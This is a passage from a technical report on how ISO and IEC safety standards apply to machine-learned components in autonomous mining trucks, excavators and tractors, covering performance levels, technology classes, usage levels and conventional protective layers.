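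The perception clause of ISO 17757 matters most for a learned component. The 2017 edition defined a perception system as sensors used to "detect, locate and recognize" a feature of interest. The contents list of the 2019 edition includes four failure modes: detecting an object late or not at all, detecting one that does not exist, putting it in the wrong place, and misclassifying it. All four apply to a neural network, and "misclassification" is also a standard machine-learning term. But neither the definition nor any heading in the contents list mentions machine learning, training or data. The requirements for perception, in clause 7.3, take up about a page at most.

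Navigation and the task planner, the software that decides which job the machine does next, each have a clause that sets out risks and then requirements. A learned planner would fall under the task planner clause, though again no heading refers to learning. An assessor of a learned component should read clauses 7.3, 8.3 and 9.3 line by line and ask what test result would show that the machine had failed each requirement.

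ISO 17757 is usually easy to apply to brakes and steering because it uses measured tests from older standards, such as ISO 3450 for the brakes of wheeled machines. The 2017 edition does not do this for detecting people. ISO 16001, which has tests for object detection systems on earth-moving machines, is not among the nine standards that the edition makes binding by reference.

### Communications, supervision and access

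The communications clause covers risks, failure modes, their causes and "safety messages". In the 2017 contents list, two subclauses had the same title, "Communication security"; in 2019 ISO renamed them "Communication integrity" and "Cyber security". Trucks at Christmas Creek and Goonyella reversed after a lost connection returned. An assessor who has read about these incidents would use this clause to ask what a machine does both when the connection drops and when it comes back.

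Another clause covers the supervisor system, which ISO describes as the "command and control centre" for autonomous operation. An informative annex gives guidance on supervision. The dozer collision at Wilpinjong is a reason to include the number of machines per supervisor in any assessment.

The clause on access to the autonomous operating zone does the most to keep people safe in a mine. ISO defines an access control system as a physical barrier, or a virtual or electronic system, that monitors, authorises and controls the movement of people and equipment between zones and other areas. The definition covers movement between areas, so a system could meet it and still give no warning of a vehicle already inside the zone, as the excavator at Wilpinjong was. The assessor has to ask separately how the system keeps track of everyone in the zone.

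The last new item in the 2019 edition is a form for checking conformity, which takes up about eleven of the standard's 47 pages. A manufacturer can offer a completed form as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on who filled in the form and what tests support each ticked item.

### Whether ISO is revising it

No revision of ISO 17757 appears to be under way. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition without changes on 6 December 2024, after a periodic review. It lists that edition as current and shows no replacement.

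People in the working group had expected more than a confirmation. Nishijima (2019), another Komatsu engineer, reports that in April 2018 the group split its work into a short-term amendment and a longer second phase that would cover stop systems. In October 2020 Burgess-Limerick (2020) told a conference that the group was looking for ideas for revisions and additions. The standard was confirmed four years later, so its stop clause still predates the boarding incident of December 2019, which is the best argument for revising the clause.

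### ISO 18497 and the causes of a missed person

ISO published the four parts of ISO 18497 in July 2024 to replace a single document from 2018. Part 1, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers vocabulary and sets out general design principles for operator presence, start-up, modes, alarms, monitoring and faults. ISO avoided the six levels of automation that the car industry uses because farm machines are too varied for a level to determine what protection they need. An assessor therefore can't judge whether a tractor complies from a manufacturer's claim that it is "level 4".

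All four parts of ISO 18497 apply only to hazards that the manufacturer identifies as significant in its risk assessment. They do not apply to forestry or to driving on public roads. They also do not specify which of their design principles apply to a given machine, or set more detailed requirements for design and verification. The manufacturer decides which principles apply, and a later type C standard may supply the detailed requirements.

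In Part 2, on obstacle protection, ISO requires designers to prevent missed detections, late detections, misclassification and errors in locating a person or obstacle. This is sensibly read as a requirement to go through the causes of such errors and show what has been done about each, because no detector could comply with the literal wording. ISO states in the same part that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions.

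ISO helps by listing typical causes, including 18 for missed or late detection. Crops or dust may hide a person, and low sun may blind a camera. A tractor pitching over rough ground may point its laser scanner at the sky. A thermal camera can't pick out somebody whose temperature matches the surroundings, and a colour camera can't pick out somebody whose clothing matches the crop. Other programs on the same processor may slow the detector down. Most of the causes are physical, and an assessor can turn nearly all of them into tests.

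Machine learning appears under misclassification, where one of the four causes is a model that is inadequate to interpret the real conditions, "e.g. due to training or validation". This is far more direct than anything in the headings of ISO 17757, and it applies to the network on Deere's tractor. The phrase entitles an assessor to ask which conditions the training images covered and how the manufacturer checked the result, but it does not specify what an adequate answer would be. It also appears in an example, and examples in ISO standards illustrate requirements without adding to them.

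The title of ISO 18497 Part 3, "Autonomous operating zones", could mislead somebody used to mining, where ISO 17757 has a clause on controlling who enters. Part 3 covers only systems that stop the machine from accidentally leaving its zone. The zone itself is outside its scope, including its location and the type of fence or virtual line around it.

The European version of ISO 18497 part 3 has an annex that matches its clauses to the safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. The annex marks starting, stopping and uncontrolled movements as "not covered". Under EU law, once the Commission has cited a suitable standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. For part 3, that presumption would not cover whether the tractor stops for a person.

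### What counts as a pass

Part 4 of ISO 18497, on verification and validation, lists five verification methods: inspection, measurement, test, simulation and analysis (ISO, 2024). A table gives the minimum verification for each clause of the other parts. For the clause on missed detections, the minimum is two of the five methods. Tests include injecting faults and checking whether the machine detects people. Most of the examples of analysis are conventional methods that start from the failure of a component, such as failure modes and effects analysis. STPA is not among the examples, but ISO allows other methods.

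The validator then checks whether the tests, simulations and analyses were "appropriate", whether they show the intended reduction in risk, and whether the control system reaches its intended performance level under ISO 25119 or ISO 13849. The validator also checks the instructions for the user.

These requirements contain no numbers. They do not specify how many times a person should walk in front of the tractor, in what light or posture, or how many times the tractor may fail to stop. Test objects and example procedures are in informative annexes to part 4, and obstacle detection performance is in an informative annex to part 2, so these annexes cannot set a compulsory pass mark. In effect, a detector passes when it meets the manufacturer's own target in tests that the validator considers appropriate, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same results. A certificate that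 only cites ISO 18497 is therefore close to useless for judging a learned detector. The reader also needs the target, the test conditions and the number of misses.

The 2018 edition of ISO 18497 was more concrete in one respect, because it had a standard test obstacle. Researchers who worked with it describe a barrel-shaped object that stood in for a person. A common obstacle lets laboratories repeat each other's tests and buyers compare machines. It also gives a clear criterion for failure, which is that the tractor hits the barrel.

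Testing with a barrel in place of a person suits some sensors better than others. A bumper bar or a simple laser scanner responds to physical properties, so a barrel of the right size and reflectivity can be a reasonable substitute. A neural network responds to whatever distinguished the classes in its training images. A manufacturer could train a network on thousands of pictures of the barrel and pass the test every time with a detector that cannot detect people. A milder version of this problem can arise without dishonesty, because engineers naturally collect images of the object their machine will have to detect.

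The 2024 edition partly fixes this. An informative annex to part 4 lists physical properties that a tester might need to reproduce, including colour, density, electrical properties and how an object absorbs radiation. The tester can choose those that the machine's sensor depends on. But the new edition covers test objects only in guidance and sets no compulsory result for detecting them. This is defensible, because a pass mark for a slow vineyard robot would hardly suit a large tractor, but it leaves buyers without a common test until ISO writes standards for particular machines.

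### Keeping people out or detecting them

The two standards reflect different ways of protecting people. Mines rely first on controlling access, with the truck's own detector as a backup if access control fails. Most farms do not control access in this way, so the machine's detector is often the main protection.

The more often people enter a machine's path, the better its detector has to be. In an invented example, access control at a mine lets an unannounced person into a truck's path once in 10,000 operating hours, and the truck's detector misses one such person in 100. The result is one missed encounter per million hours. If somebody steps into a tractor's path once every 100 hours, the tractor's detector can miss only one person in 10,000 to achieve the same rate, so its miss rate must be 100 times lower than the truck's.

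How often people enter a machine's path is unknown in both industries. Farm fields can be very empty, so some tractors may meet a stranger less often than a haul truck does. An assessor should ask the manufacturer for its estimate of this rate, because any claim about the detector depends on it.

The incident records also show the weaknesses of access control. It depends on working equipment in every vehicle and accounts poorly for people on foot, and drivers who are allowed on site still stray into a truck's path. These weaknesses do not make on-board detection alone the better strategy. A machine with both access rules and detectors is safer than a machine with only one, because the two tend to fail for different reasons and each covers some of the other's failures.

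The choice depends more on control of the land than on the industry. A sugar estate with private roads and its own workforce could copy much of a mine's system: locked gates, position units in every pickup, and a control room that tracks who is in each field. An assessor could then draw on ISO 17757, since ISO says its principles can apply to other worksite machines. A small quarry with a public footpath along its edge has the same problem as a farm, because people it doesn't control can come near its machines, even though its trucks fall under the mining standard.

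### Construction sites fall between the two

ISO 17757 covers earth-moving machinery, including dozers, excavators and loaders, so on paper it applies to construction sites as well as mines. It suits bulk earthworks well, because a contractor building a dam or a motorway embankment can fence off the area, run only driverless machines inside it and admit people only when the machines have stopped.

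Keeping people away from an autonomous excavator gets harder as the building goes up. The terrain changes daily, so the boundary has to move too. Surveyors, pipe layers and delivery drivers from a dozen firms need to work close to the excavator, so excluding them would stop the job. The machine therefore needs a detector that can tell a worker from a stack of formwork at a few metres. This is the strategy used on farms, applied in harder conditions, but ISO 18497 covers only agricultural uses.

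ISO 17757 is also better suited to machines that drive from one place to another. Its brake tests measure how quickly a machine stops travelling, but not how quickly an excavator's boom stops swinging, and a swinging boom can injure somebody even when the tracks are still. The risk assessment should identify this hazard, but the assessor will need a separate requirement and test for it.

Two related standards help to some extent. One is ISO 21815, whose first part covers earth-moving, underground mining and road construction machinery, according to a Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) consultation on adopting it.

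| Standard | Subject | Use on a driverless machine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 16001 | Object detection systems and visibility aids on earth-moving machines, with performance tests | Can show that a sensor detects a defined test object around the machine | Meant for machines with an operator who responds to the warning |
| ISO 21815 | Collision warning and collision avoidance | Gives shared terms and principles for systems that warn or intervene | General principles do not show that a particular trained detector is good enough |

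Neither ISO 17757 nor ISO 18497 gives an assessor grounds to approve a trained detector as the only safeguard for people working around an excavator. On a crowded site, it is better for now to limit what the machine may do while anyone is near, for example by halting it whenever a worker enters its reach. The decision to halt then depends on the equipment that detects the worker, so that equipment needs separate assurance.

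### The conclusion on machine learning and its exception

*Safety of machinery* (2021), a short ISO technical report numbered ISO/TR 22100-5, addresses machine learning in machinery. It concludes that the ordinary risk assessment in ISO 12100 can "completely" address the risks that machine learning adds, as long as the manufacturer specifies the machine's intended use and limits.

ISO gives examples of machines in which it sees no new hazard from machine learning. One is a herbicide sprayer from Blue River Technology, which Deere owns. A neural network classifies each plant as a crop or a weed, and the nozzles spray the weeds. A mistake wastes herbicide or leaves a weed unsprayed, but the cab protects the operator from the spray either way. Another example is a laser cutter that learns better ways of removing cut parts, where guards keep people away from the cutting table.

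The example in which machine learning does affect safety is a driverless factory vehicle. Without machine learning, the vehicle follows fixed routes that are mostly separate from people. When learned software chooses the route and speed, the vehicle may pass through areas where people work. ISO warns that this could lead to higher speeds, sudden changes of direction, and movement through gaps that are too narrow. Its remedies are sensors that detect people and slow or stop the vehicle, a detection area that changes with the vehicle's speed and position, and a speed limit low enough that any contact does no harm.

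In this design the learned software plans, and other equipment protects people if the plan is bad. The same reasoning applies to a haul truck with a learned planner and a conventional laser detector, except for the cap on speed, because contact with a loaded haul truck is dangerous at any useful speed. An assessor could accept the truck's planner without knowing why it picks one route over another, provided that the limits on speed and space hold and the detector works.

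The difficulty is that ISO's scope excludes safety systems that use artificial intelligence, such as safety-related sensors. It also excludes applications designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. The argument for the factory vehicle needs a detector that reliably finds people, but because of the exclusion, ISO never considers a learned one. On Deere's tractor, the network is that detector. So is the trained dust filter in a Caterpillar truck, if the truck has no second path from the laser to the brakes. For these machines, the assessor has to establish that "sensors detect people", which ISO assumes.

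ISO drew the line there because safety-related control systems have their own standards. But a supplier of a learned detector could quote the report's conclusion accurately and still mislead a buyer. The report also directs readers to ISO 17757 for autonomous machinery. That standard has no heading on machine learning and refers assessors to standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, whose methods assume that engineers can specify the software's behaviour.

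### Drafts aimed at the gap

ISO has started to fill the gap with new standards. The main one for mines and construction sites is ISO's *Earth moving machinery*, a committee draft numbered ISO/CD 6135. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a crouching worker. The French title, in ISO's *Engins de terrassement*, is more explicit and refers to control systems with non-deterministic aspects. According to DIN's *Earth moving machinery*, a project page from the German standards body, the group responsible for the functional safety of control systems began work on the project in March 2025. ISO opened the consultation on the draft on 19 May 2026.

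The draft is to cover design, verification, validation and monitoring during operation. Its scope includes a network that the manufacturer trains, freezes and installs, but excludes machines that keep learning after development. Its processes will also apply when somebody moves an existing system to new operating conditions, for example when a detector trained in dry Australian mines is sold for use in a snowy Canadian mine.

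A companion, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO/WD 25366), is still a working draft. It proposes to assess automated controls with techniques from human factors, the study of how people perform their work, because these controls replace or enhance an operator's performance. The idea has some appeal, since human drivers are certified without tracing requirements to the workings of their brains, but it will need care because a neural network may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a tired driver.

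ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO/NP 26604-1) proposes a standard for autonomous soil-working machines, including those that plough, weed mechanically or level land. It would set safety requirements and the means of verifying them, which ISO 18497 lacks. The proposal excludes "partially or fully self-evolving behavior" without saying, as the earth-moving draft does, that learning during development is acceptable. It also excludes machines that let an operator in the cab complete part of the autonomous work cycle by hand. This would be the first detailed standard for autonomous tillage, but it might not apply to Deere's tillage tractor, which uses a trained network and whose cab may give a driver that option.

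## Setting the required integrity and deciding where a learned component may be used

ISO 17757 and ISO 18497 leave each manufacturer to determine how dependable its safety functions must be. Manufacturers do this with the functional safety standards, starting from the injury a failure could cause and ending with a required SIL or PL. If a safety function uses a learned component, someone must also judge whether the development rules for that level can apply to the component.

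### From a possible injury to a required level

ISO 13849 has the simplest method. For each safety function, the manufacturer assumes the function is absent and answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the injury would be serious rather than slight and reversible, whether people come within reach of the hazard frequently or for long periods rather than seldom and briefly, and whether they would have little chance of getting out of the way once the danger appears. The answers determine the required performance level.

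| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance hardly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

If a driverless tractor fails to stop for a person ahead, the injury is likely to be serious. ISO 13849 suggests choosing "frequent" when exposure occurs more than once every 15 minutes, which would be unusual in a field, so the required performance level is c or d, depending on whether the person can avoid the tractor. At 10 km/h the tractor covers less than 3 metres a second, and an alert adult could step aside, but a small child or a crouching worker wearing ear protectors might not. Level d is the more sensible choice because the stop function exists to protect people who don't get out of the way.

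A haul truck can require a higher level, e, because manned vehicles share its roads all shift and their drivers may not be able to avoid it. In the 2014 collision, the water-cart driver tried to avoid the truck but reacted too late. A mine could argue that access control makes exposure rare and lowers the level to d, but the access control would then be performing a safety function and would need its own required level.

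Avoidance needs particular care when assessing a driverless machine. On an ordinary tractor, the driver can often press the brake when an electronic function malfunctions, and the manufacturer can fairly count this in the risk assessment. If the manufacturer reuses that assessment for the driverless version, it wrongly assumes a driver is there to brake.

### What the levels mean in numbers

Each level corresponds to a band of permitted dangerous failures per hour. *Functional safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the bands for SIL. The PL bands in ISO 13849 match these, except that PL b and c both correspond to SIL 1.

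| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |

A function at the upper limit of PL d could fail dangerously about once every million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 tractors that each work 1,000 hours a year reaches a million hours every year, so it could have about one such failure a year.

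For functions needed less than once a year on average, IEC 61508 has a second scale based on the probability that the function fails when called on. For SIL 2, this probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Lundteigen gives the example of a function that fails once in 200 demands. If that function is needed once a year, the accident it should prevent happens about once in 200 years.

In the earlier invented comparison of a truck and a tractor, one detector missed one person in 100 and the other missed one in 10,000, but both missed one encounter per million hours. If every missed encounter counts as a dangerous failure, both detectors are at the upper limit of PL d. That leaves no allowance for a broken camera or a stuck brake valve, which count toward the same limit.

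A detector maker therefore can't honestly sell "a PL d person detector" without stating how often it expects people to appear.

### Which standard governs which machine

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, which applies to every industry. Committees for particular industries have written their own standards on the same principles or adjusted older standards to follow them.

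| Standard | Machines | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Any, and components sold to several industries | SIL 1 to 4 |
| IEC 62061 | Machinery in general | SIL 1 to 3 |
| ISO 13849 | Machinery in general | PL a to e |
| ISO 19014 | Earth-moving machines | Machine performance level a to e |
| ISO 25119 | Tractors and farm and forestry machines | Agricultural performance level a to e |

Manufacturers may choose between IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. According to Lundteigen, both exist because ISO 13849 was already in wide use when the IEC introduced a standard closer to IEC 61508. IEC 62061 determines the SIL by adding points, with a separate score for how likely the dangerous event is.

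ISO 19014 is the natural starting point for a dozer, and ISO 25119 for a tractor. Like ISO 13849, both begin with severity, exposure and avoidance, but they use finer scales and call the third factor *controllability*. They use the same letters as ISO 13849 but assign them by different scoring rules, so a certificate should state which standard its "d" refers to.

Builders usually apply several of these standards to a single machine. They may assess the complete stopping function under ISO 25119 and buy a safety controller that its supplier certified under IEC 61508. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article from an engineering consultancy, reports a shortage of complex parts that comply with IEC 61508 and suit mobile machinery, namely three-dimensional laser scanners and computing platforms. Builders therefore look to parts developed under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, and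 the next edition of IEC 61508 begins to address how they may use them. They still need to check that these parts can withstand the vibration, dust and working hours of a mine.

### Faults that engineers calculate and faults that they prevent

To compare a function with the bands, an engineer takes the failure rates of the sensor, controller and valve, allows for duplicated parts and self-tests, and works out a failure rate for the whole function. This calculation covers only random hardware failures, so an assessor cannot use it alone to decide whether every function complies.

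Systematic faults, such as coding errors, have no such number. The draft software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". The manufacturer instead follows methods prescribed for the required level, and may claim the target failure rate for the function if it meets all the requirements of the standard. IEC 61508 has a separate measure of confidence in the handling of systematic faults, called *systematic capability*.

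The prescribed methods come in tables that show how strongly each technique is recommended at each SIL. In Lundteigen's adaptation of the table on programming languages, a strongly typed language, which lets the compiler catch many mistakes, is "highly recommended" at every level. Systematic checking for error-prone language features becomes highly recommended only at SIL 3. The industry relies on experience and judgement, not a formula, to link these techniques to one failure in 10 million hours, so even for ordinary software that number is partly a convention.

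The tractor's network could label a crouching worker as ground even when the cameras, computer and code all work correctly. The random-failure calculation does not cover this error, because no hardware has failed. The error fits the formal definition of a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove. The same image will produce the same wrong answer every time, and retraining might fix it. But the prescribed methods work by finding mistakes in the requirements or code, and this error may not come from either.

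The errors look random because the scenes in front of the tractor vary and the network gets some of them wrong. The error rate depends on the mix of scenes as well as on the network, so it will change when the tractor moves from stubble to tall maize and can't be treated like the failure rate of a valve. Two copies of one network given the same image will make the same mistake, so duplication doesn't help as it does with two valves of the same type, which seldom stick at the same moment.

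*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) concludes that the usual procedure of setting a SIL and then picking the measures listed for it can hardly be carried over to machine learning. It proposes an assurance case, which is much the same as a safety case, to argue that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. This suits machine learning better than a fixed list does, but it relies more on the assessor, who has to judge an argument instead of checking whether the manufacturer applied each measure.

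### What the 2010 edition says about artificial intelligence

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. Table A.2 of its software part, IEC 61508-3, lists techniques for software architecture, including "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in row 5. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the entry for SIL 1 is neutral. For SIL 2 to 4, the technique is "not recommended", but manufacturers can still use it if they explain why in their safety planning and the assessor agrees.

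Row 5 covers fault correction, meaning software that diagnoses faults in a running system and works around them, though people often cite it as the IEC's verdict on neural networks. It does not mention networks that do other jobs, such as detecting people in camera images. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) connects the entry to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software changes its own structure while running. A network does not do this if the manufacturer has frozen its parameters.

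We also can't conclude that the 2010 edition permits a learned detector. Lundteigen reads it as not permitting artificial intelligence at all, based on the properties that safety software should have. These include a correct specification, a design without built-in faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour, all of which are hard to achieve with a trained network. This reading is stricter than the wording of Table A.2, but it is right in practice for a neural network that performs a safety function alone, because the maker can't show by the prescribed methods that the network has these properties.

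Such objections have faded before. Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s safety engineers distrusted programmable controllers because software was less transparent than wired relays and could hide faults for years. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, gave the industry an agreed way to use them. This is only partly encouraging for machine learning. Engineers made programmable controllers acceptable by restricting how programs were written so that reviewers could follow them, but no known comparable restriction makes a large neural network readable while leaving it able to recognise people.

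### The third edition

A new edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. According to IEC (2026), the final votes on Part 1, the general requirements, and on the software part closed on 13 November 2026. *What is IEC 61508?*, a guide from The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the release date. Until then, a certificate that cites IEC 61508 refers to the 2010 edition.

The new edition contains little of its own on machine learning. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of "artificial intelligence" among the changes to Part 1, and the 2025 draft of the software part only refers to outside guidance on the subject. The drafts sort software into three technology classes. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the 2025 scope of Part 1. That scope covers class I software, and covers class II in combination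 with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III software, for which no adequate methods exist.

The scope of the draft software part has a different list, which names all three classes and attaches no condition to the second or third, although a note refers readers to the outside documents. If this difference remains in the published edition, a supplier could quote the software part to suggest that IEC 61508 covers its class III network. The scope of Part 1 is the better guide because it states the condition.

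A note in the draft of Part 1 could also mislead buyers. It allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a person detector running on a "SIL 2 computer", even though the SIL covers only how dependably the computer performs its calculations. The title of one annex in the software part, "Data Driven Systems", could cause a similar misunderstanding, because the annex's headings concern systems that engineers configure by setting parameters, not systems that learn from data.

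Gofore's engineer thinks it understandable that the new edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms but doesn't go into detail. He thinks the subject isn't ready yet, and expects it to be ready at about the same time as an app that can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

### Technology classes and usage levels

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a joint technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. A technical report gives guidance and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a tractor to TR 5469. The report is useful because it separates how well engineers can assure a technology from how much depends on it, two questions that people often confuse.

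The *technology class* answers the first question:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known set of further methods fills the gap.

The *usage level* answers the second:

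| Level | Where the AI technology is | Example on a driverless tractor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A network decides whether to stop for a person |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making its decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty camera |
| B1 | Only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A learned tool generates the stopping logic |
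| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | A learned tool suggests extra test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the tractor early, before a conventional safety function has to stop it |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A network counts weeds on its own computer |

The tractor examples are illustrations, and the level of a diagnostic function can change with how much depends on it.

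The classification table combines class and level. Existing standards apply to class I at every level, and to every class at level D because the technology can't affect safety there. For class II at levels A1 to C, the manufacturer has to assemble "an appropriate set of requirements" from existing standards and the methods discussed in the report. For class III at levels A1 to C, there is no known route. The technology may learn only during development at levels A1 to C, but it may keep learning in use at level D.

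Every class II cell from A1 to C contains the same phrase, so the table does not show how much less evidence an aid at level C needs than a sole stopping function at A1. The manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on the difference.

The type of model does not determine the class either. One product can contain elements of different classes. The libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained model is more likely class II or III. A simple learned rule can also be class I if engineers can analyse and confirm its parameters. A dust filter with four learned thresholds might qualify, but one with 10 million parameters would not.

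A component belongs in class II rather than class III if the additional methods are good enough for the job. ISO and IEC suggest dividing the work into data collection, training and operation, setting out the desired properties of each stage, and then choosing methods and acceptance criteria for those properties. The manufacturer also needs an overall argument that these criteria fit the risk people are prepared to accept. The class is a conclusion drawn from this work, not a label the manufacturer can simply assign, and two assessors who disagree about the tests could put the same detector in different classes.

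### How Annex A maps the old techniques onto a network

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and comments on whether each technique suits AI. Many rows are marked only "applicable". The useful comments distinguish the software that runs a model from the model itself.

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Comment in Annex A | What it means for the tractor's detector |
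|---|---|---|
| Coding standards | Suitable for libraries, very difficult for models | Reviewers can check the code but not the parameters |
| Tests that run 100% of statements or branches | Possible for code, but covering the range of inputs can be difficult | A complete score gives little information about crouching workers |
| Formal verification | Some is possible, hardly for the whole system | A proof might cover a small part, but not "detects people" |
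| Diverse monitoring | Possible, including with different training data | A second network needs different examples as well as different code |
| Certified tools | Difficult, since developers train with ordinary commercial software | The tool that converts the model for the tractor is easier to certify than the training software |
| AI for fault correction | Under review for a later edition | The 2010 entry settles nothing |

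The row on test coverage matters most. Conventional software has many branches, and a test that runs them all at least exercises every decision a programmer wrote. A neural network typically has no branching statements, as another row of Annex A states, so one photograph of an empty field could run nearly all of its code. A report of "100% coverage" would then be accurate but provide almost no useful evidence about the network.

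Some rows of Annex A are less convincing. The annex lists stateless design, in which software keeps no memory between cycles, as "not appropriate" for AI, but a network that classifies each camera frame independently is about as stateless as software can be. An assessor should treat the annex as a list of points to consider. The annex follows the tables of IEC 61508-3, so users of ISO 19014 and ISO 25119 also have to find the matching clauses in their own standards.

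### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of artificial intelligence and functional safety experts is writing it. Certifiers need the first part, since it will contain requirements that a manufacturer can meet or fail to meet. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, states that users should apply the specification together with the relevant functional safety standards, so it will not replace ISO 25119 or ISO 19014.

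The latest step recorded in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is the close of voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which covers the examples, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early text that can still change a good deal. IEC 61508 could therefore come out in 2027 with a reference to class II requirements that are not yet final. A manufacturer that wants a certificate in the meantime can use the drafts to prepare its evidence, but the certificate should identify them as drafts.

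### A person detector at three usage levels

Suppose the maker of a driverless tractor has settled on PL d for the function "stop for a person in the path" and has a neural network that finds people in camera images. What the maker has to prove depends on what it uses the network for.

If the network alone decides whether to stop, its usage level is A1. The maker can calculate the failure rate of the cameras, computer and brake valve, and develop the surrounding code by the prescribed methods. Neither covers the trained parameters, which are class II at best. For those parameters, the maker has to show which people and conditions the training data covered, set a permitted number of missed encounters, test against it and explain why the tests represent the fields where customers will work. It also has to freeze the network and repeat the relevant evidence after each retraining. If the assessor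 finds the argument inadequate, the network is class III and TR 5469 has no route to approval. Even if the assessor accepts the argument, "PL d" for this function depends largely on that one judgement, because no published standard gives a pass mark.

Level C requires a different design, in which a separately assured conventional safety function must reach PL d without help from the network. The network only slows the tractor earlier. Evidence about people the network misses then matters much less, but the maker still has to show that the network can't block or delay the conventional stop. The maker also has to estimate how the network changes how often the conventional function has to act. TR 5469 gives such a change in demand as its example of level C. Demand falls if the network slows the tractor in good time, but it may rise if the network's range lets the maker raise the working speed.

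A simple check is whether the tractor's risk would still be acceptable at its normal working speed with the network switched off. If so, level C is plausible. But if the conventional function is a bumper bar that protects people only at walking pace, and the tractor drives at 15 km/h because the network can detect people far ahead, then the network is performing the safety function. Its level is A1, however the manufacturer describes it.

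At level D, the same detector might count the people who cross a field so that the farmer can see which gates they use. It sends nothing to the drive or brakes. The maker has to show that a fault in the network cannot take processor time, memory, power or radio capacity from the stopping function. This is easy to show if the network runs on a separate computer. On a shared computer, the maker needs a hypervisor or similar software to keep the programs apart, and has to assure that software too. The safety assessment does not depend on how well the network recognises people, so the network may even keep learning while in use.

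| | A1: sole stopping function | C: extra aid | D: separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must reach PL d | The complete function, including the network | The conventional function alone | The conventional function alone |
| Main evidence about the network | Data, training, missed encounters, fit to the field | Effect on demand, inability to obstruct a stop | Separation only |
| Effect of a missed person | The tractor may hit them | The conventional function has to act | None on stopping |
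| Learning in use | No | No | Possible |

It is easy to misjudge whether a model belongs at level C or D when its output goes to a person. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places a model at level D because an independent conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But the model is meant to make operators more aware of a gas leak. If they delay an evacuation because its forecast looks harmless, the model has affected safety even though the shutdown system is unaffected. Level C seems more cautious. The tractor's detector would raise the same problem if its screen showed "no people nearby" to someone deciding whether to restart.

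### A learned path planner

A planner chooses where the tractor goes and how fast. It is at level A1 if nothing else keeps the tractor away from a ditch or a person. The maker must then argue that the planner chooses safely in every situation the operating conditions allow, which is at least as hard as arguing that the detector is safe.

Level C is much easier to reach for a planner than for a detector, because conventional software can check a proposed path. It can calculate whether the path stays inside the mapped boundary and below a speed limit, regardless of how the planner produced it. The planner still affects how often the other protections have to act, since a route past a busy farm gate brings more encounters than one along the far hedge. The maker can limit this effect by closing certain areas to the planner or capping the machine's speed there.

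If the planner runs only in the office and produces a fixed route for conventional software to follow, it belongs at level B. An engineer can then inspect the route before the tractor uses it. To qualify for level D, the planner could run on the tractor in a trial that records its proposals but never carries them out.

The level C argument for a planner fails if the tractor's own neural detector checks that the path is free of people. The arithmetic would still keep the tractor inside its boundary, but the detector would be at level A1 and would need all the evidence required at that level.

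## Adding a conventional protective layer around the learned component

The most common way to certify a machine that contains a neural network is to add a conventional protective layer so that the network itself doesn't need to be certified. This layer enforces limits on the machine's speed, position and distance from obstacles, and stops the machine if it crosses one. The network then counts only as an extra aid, at usage level C, provided that the layer gives sufficient protection without it at normal working speed. A slow tractor can come close to meeting this condition with sensors already on the market, but a haul truck at full speed can't.

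### Supervision, switching and redundancy

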